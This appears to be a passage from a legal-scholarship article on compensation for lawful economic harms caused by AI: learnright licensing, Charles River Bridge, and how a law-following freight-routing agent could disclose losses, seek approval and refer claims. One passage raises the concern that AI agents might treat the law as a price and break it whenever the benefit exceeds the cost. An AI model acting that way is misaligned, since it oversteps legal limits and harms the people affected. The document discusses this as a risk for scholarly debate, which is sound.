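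Pasquale, Malone and Ting (2025), in *Copyright, Learnright, and Fair Use*, want to give copyright holders a new right, which they call a "learnright", to license their work for AI training. They think the law treats machines that process text more generously than people who read it. A developer would have to agree on terms with the copyright holder before training on the work.

In Calabresi and Melamed's terms, a learnright is a property rule. Other scholars have proposed levies on developers or compulsory licenses, which are liability rules. The usual reason for a liability rule, that owners may hold out, is weak here. A developer that can't get one novel can train on thousands of others, so few authors could demand much more than their work is worth to the developer.

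The cost of making millions of agreements is a better reason for not requiring consent. Suppose a developer would pay up to $10 per work to train on ten million works. If finding each owner and agreeing on terms costs $15, the developer won't sign any licenses. Authors could preserve consent at a reasonable cost by letting a few organizations bargain for them, as songwriters do, while keeping the right to withdraw their work.

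A learnright makes sense as a way to pay for training data, but it would still be a poor way to compensate people for losing work, because the payment wouldn't depend on how much they lost. At these prices, an illustrator with 20 drawings in the training data would get $200, even if the model later cost her half her income. Another illustrator whose drawings the developer never used might lose just as much and get nothing.

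### Lost jobs and lost customers

The law has long left people to bear their own losses from competition. In 1785 Massachusetts gave a company a charter to build a toll bridge over the Charles River between Boston and Charlestown. In 1828 it let another company build the Warren Bridge close by, which would become free to cross once its tolls had covered its costs. The old bridge soon lost its income. Its owners argued that the state had implicitly promised in their charter not to authorize a competitor.

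In *Charles River Bridge v. Warren Bridge* (1837), the Supreme Court refused to read into a bridge company's charter a promise that the state would not authorize a competing bridge. Chief Justice Taney warned that if charters contained such promises, the old turnpike companies could demand payment from the railroads and canals that had taken their traffic, and the country would have to wait for new transport until every old company's claims were satisfied.

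The case was about a charter rather than a takings clause, but Taney's worry applies to both. Nearly every improvement costs some competitor money. If competitors had to be compensated for those losses, a baker who opened a better shop would have to pay every baker whose customers she attracted. Most people would be worse off if she couldn't afford to open. Customers also aren't a shopkeeper's property, so although she owns her shop, she has no right to stop people from shopping elsewhere.

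The first bridge had itself ruined a ferry whose income belonged to Harvard College, and the legislature made the bridge company pay Harvard £200 a year. So a legislature can make compensation for lost business a condition of the permission it grants, even if courts won't require it. Compensation was easier to arrange here because there was only one loser, with an old grant from the state and a known income.

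Michelman's fairness test usually supports the rule against compensating people for losses from competition. A translator who loses a client to a cheaper rival has spent her life buying cheaper food and clothes because other people faced competition, so she probably gains more than she loses over the long run. The argument is weaker if AI removes most of the demand for her occupation at once and also does the jobs she might have moved to, because her loss is then much larger and lower prices are less likely to make up for it.

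Even so, the developer may be the wrong party to charge. Suppose a translator earned $50,000 a year. Her clients now pay $1,000 for an AI system instead, and she finds other work at $30,000. She has lost $20,000, and her clients have saved $49,000. Their savings are more than enough to compensate her, but the developer has received only $1,000, before its own costs. On the beneficiary-pays reading of *Armstrong*, most of the compensation should come from the clients.

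There may be thousands of such clients, many of whom never hired a human translator and never would have. Several developers may sell similar systems, and she can't prove which of them caused her to lose which client. Weil concedes that liability works badly when the chain of causes is long and complicated.

Only a government can collect a little from everyone who gains and pay the people who lose the most, without having to establish which company caused each loss. It can also help workers, such as cashiers and clerks, who owned nothing that a takings clause protects. The United States long offered training and income support to workers who could show that they had lost their jobs to imports. A program for AI would work better if it paid anyone whose income fell sharply, because workers rarely know whether AI, a recession or a bad manager ended their jobs.

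If taxpayers fund relief for these losses, developers have no more reason than before to avoid causing them. This matters less for losses from competition than for losses from accidents, because we generally don't want to discourage developers from making translation cheaper. A tax on AI companies could fund part of the relief program, but it should be an ordinary tax, based on how much money the program needs. Calling it damages would wrongly imply that making a better product is an injury.

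### A license to take

The main objection to making developers pay for lawful losses is that they could then impose any loss they were willing to pay for. A pipeline company needs a regulator's certificate before it can take land by eminent domain, but developers would have a similar power without that check.

In 1897 Oliver Wendell Holmes, who later wrote the opinion about the coal under the Mahons' house, described the attitude behind this worry. His "bad man" looks at the law only to predict what will happen to him, so he would see a $4 million award for harming someone as just the price of doing it. O'Keefe and colleagues discuss this attitude and fear that AI agents could treat the law the same way on their principals' behalf, breaking it whenever the expected benefit exceeded the expected cost.

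A duty to pay gives the developer a new permission only if it replaces someone's right to refuse. The warehouse owners couldn't stop the rerouting, and the developer owed them nothing, so a duty to pay would make the change more expensive without allowing anything that was previously forbidden. The Massachusetts mill acts did replace a right to refuse, because they let mill owners flood farmers' land without consent if they paid for the damage.

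A duty to pay should add to people's existing protections and rarely replace them. Some acts should stay forbidden whatever the actor offers to pay, such as killing or injuring people, breaking into computers and committing fraud. Victims should get damages for these, and a court should also be able to order the actor to stop. The public-use requirement puts a similar limit on governments.

Other acts should need consent. If a developer wants someone's medical records or a copy of her voice, it can ask her, and her reasons for refusing may have nothing to do with money. Market value would leave out most of what she loses, as it did for Wilhelmina Dery in New London.

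Paying people for a loss without first getting their consent makes most sense when, as with the warehouse owners, the loss is purely financial, has a limit that can be estimated, and falls on too many people for separate bargains. Even then, losses from ordinary competition shouldn't require compensation. A legislature might impose the duty to pay only on systems that control most of a region's traffic or trade, where the people affected can't find another customer or another route. That line would be hard to draw well. A system with 30% of the traffic is a competitor and one with 95% is closer to a road authority, but there is no obvious cutoff between them.

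A court, an arbitrator or a public agency could set the amount of compensation, using the developer's traffic records. The developer shouldn't set it, because legal costs could push a warehouse owner into accepting a low offer, the same problem that pipeline easements raise. The developer should have to give the owners those records and, if it loses, pay their reasonable legal fees. The developer could let an AI system make the first estimate, but someone independent should decide disputes.

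Having to pay compensation can deter even a very rich developer. A company worth $1 trillion that cares only about profit still won't pay $4 million to gain $3 million. Wealth also helps in one way, because a rich company can pay what it owes.

Having to pay compensation may not prevent a harmful change if the developer gains something the comparison leaves out. Suppose the rerouting would save the shipping firms only $1 million, but would also drive a rival out of business and let the developer earn an extra $50 million later by charging higher prices. The developer would then be willing to pay the warehouse owners their $4 million. The owners would be no worse off, but the change would still do more harm than good, and competition law or a court order would have to stop it. A developer racing to be first with a new system may reason in a similar way.

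Deterrence also fails if few people claim compensation. Automatic payments based on the developer's records would prevent this and would probably lower settlement costs.

### What an agent could do by itself

An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks with little supervision. O'Keefe and colleagues want agents in high-stakes settings to be "law-following", meaning they refuse illegal orders and refuse to use illegal methods to carry out lawful ones. They most want to require this of agents that work for governments, because officials often have immunity from lawsuits, which makes damages a weak deterrent. They are less certain which rules private companies should face in advance.

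A law-following agent would have refused to attack Hugging Face, but it would still reroute the freight, because no law forbids that. *Superintelligence and Law* raises the related problem that law written by and for humans may not suit AI agents with superhuman abilities. The rule that economic losses go uncompensated works tolerably well among rival shopkeepers, but it may work badly for a system that can redirect a region's trade overnight.

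Still, a well-designed agent could do several useful things without any new law. It could look for a way to avoid the loss. Suppose another route saves the shipping firms $9.7 million instead of $10 million but spares 30 of the 40 warehouses. The owners of the other 10 lose $1 million in total, so the net gain rises from $6 million to $8.7 million.

However, the shipping firms, who are the agent's users, would be $300,000 worse off than on the first route. At the workshop that Lawfare describes, participants overwhelmingly agreed that AI chatbots meet the traditional conditions for fiduciary duties, which require someone to put another person's interests first. An agent with such a duty to the shipping firms couldn't simply give away their $300,000. Some participants suggested that agents should owe duties to a wider group, perhaps even the general public. That would let the agent consider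 the warehouse owners, but the agent would then have to decide how much each group's money counts, which is normally a legislature's job. It would be safer for the company that deploys the agent to decide in advance how much extra cost to accept to avoid harming outsiders.

The agent could also disclose the expected loss before making the change. Two months' notice might let an owner find new customers or cancel an expansion, which would reduce the loss. Before making a large change, the agent should ask a person with authority to approve it. The deployer's approval ensures that an identifiable person made the decision and can answer for it, though it isn't the same as the owners' consent.

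Finally, the agent could refer claims. If a warehouse owner writes to complain, the agent should save the relevant traffic records and pass her message to someone who can pay her or explain why she won't be paid. It shouldn't reject her claim itself or treat a missed deadline as proof against her, as Michigan's system did.

Developers would have to test for this behavior. According to *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, researchers need to measure whether AI systems uphold legal rules, not only how well they perform legal tasks. For the freight system, a good test would check whether the agent still refers a valid claim when its operator would prefer to ignore it.

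An agent can't do much more than this. O'Keefe and colleagues propose that agents should have legal duties but not legal rights, and an agent without rights would own nothing to pay with. It also has no authority to decide that the region's gain justifies the owners' loss. The developer can build the system to estimate losses to outsiders and keep the records needed to value them. The deployer can choose whether to use it, set aside money for claims, and add a charge to the shipping firms' bills. Only a legislature can require unwilling companies to pay, decide which economic losses count, and raise taxes to compensate people who lose their occupations.

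Some participants at the workshop worried that giving legal duties to agents would draw attention away from the companies that develop them. In the freight example, if the agent fails to refer a claim, its developer might say the agent broke its duty, and the owner would be left with a claim against software that has no money. A law that gives agents duties should therefore also specify which company pays when they fail.
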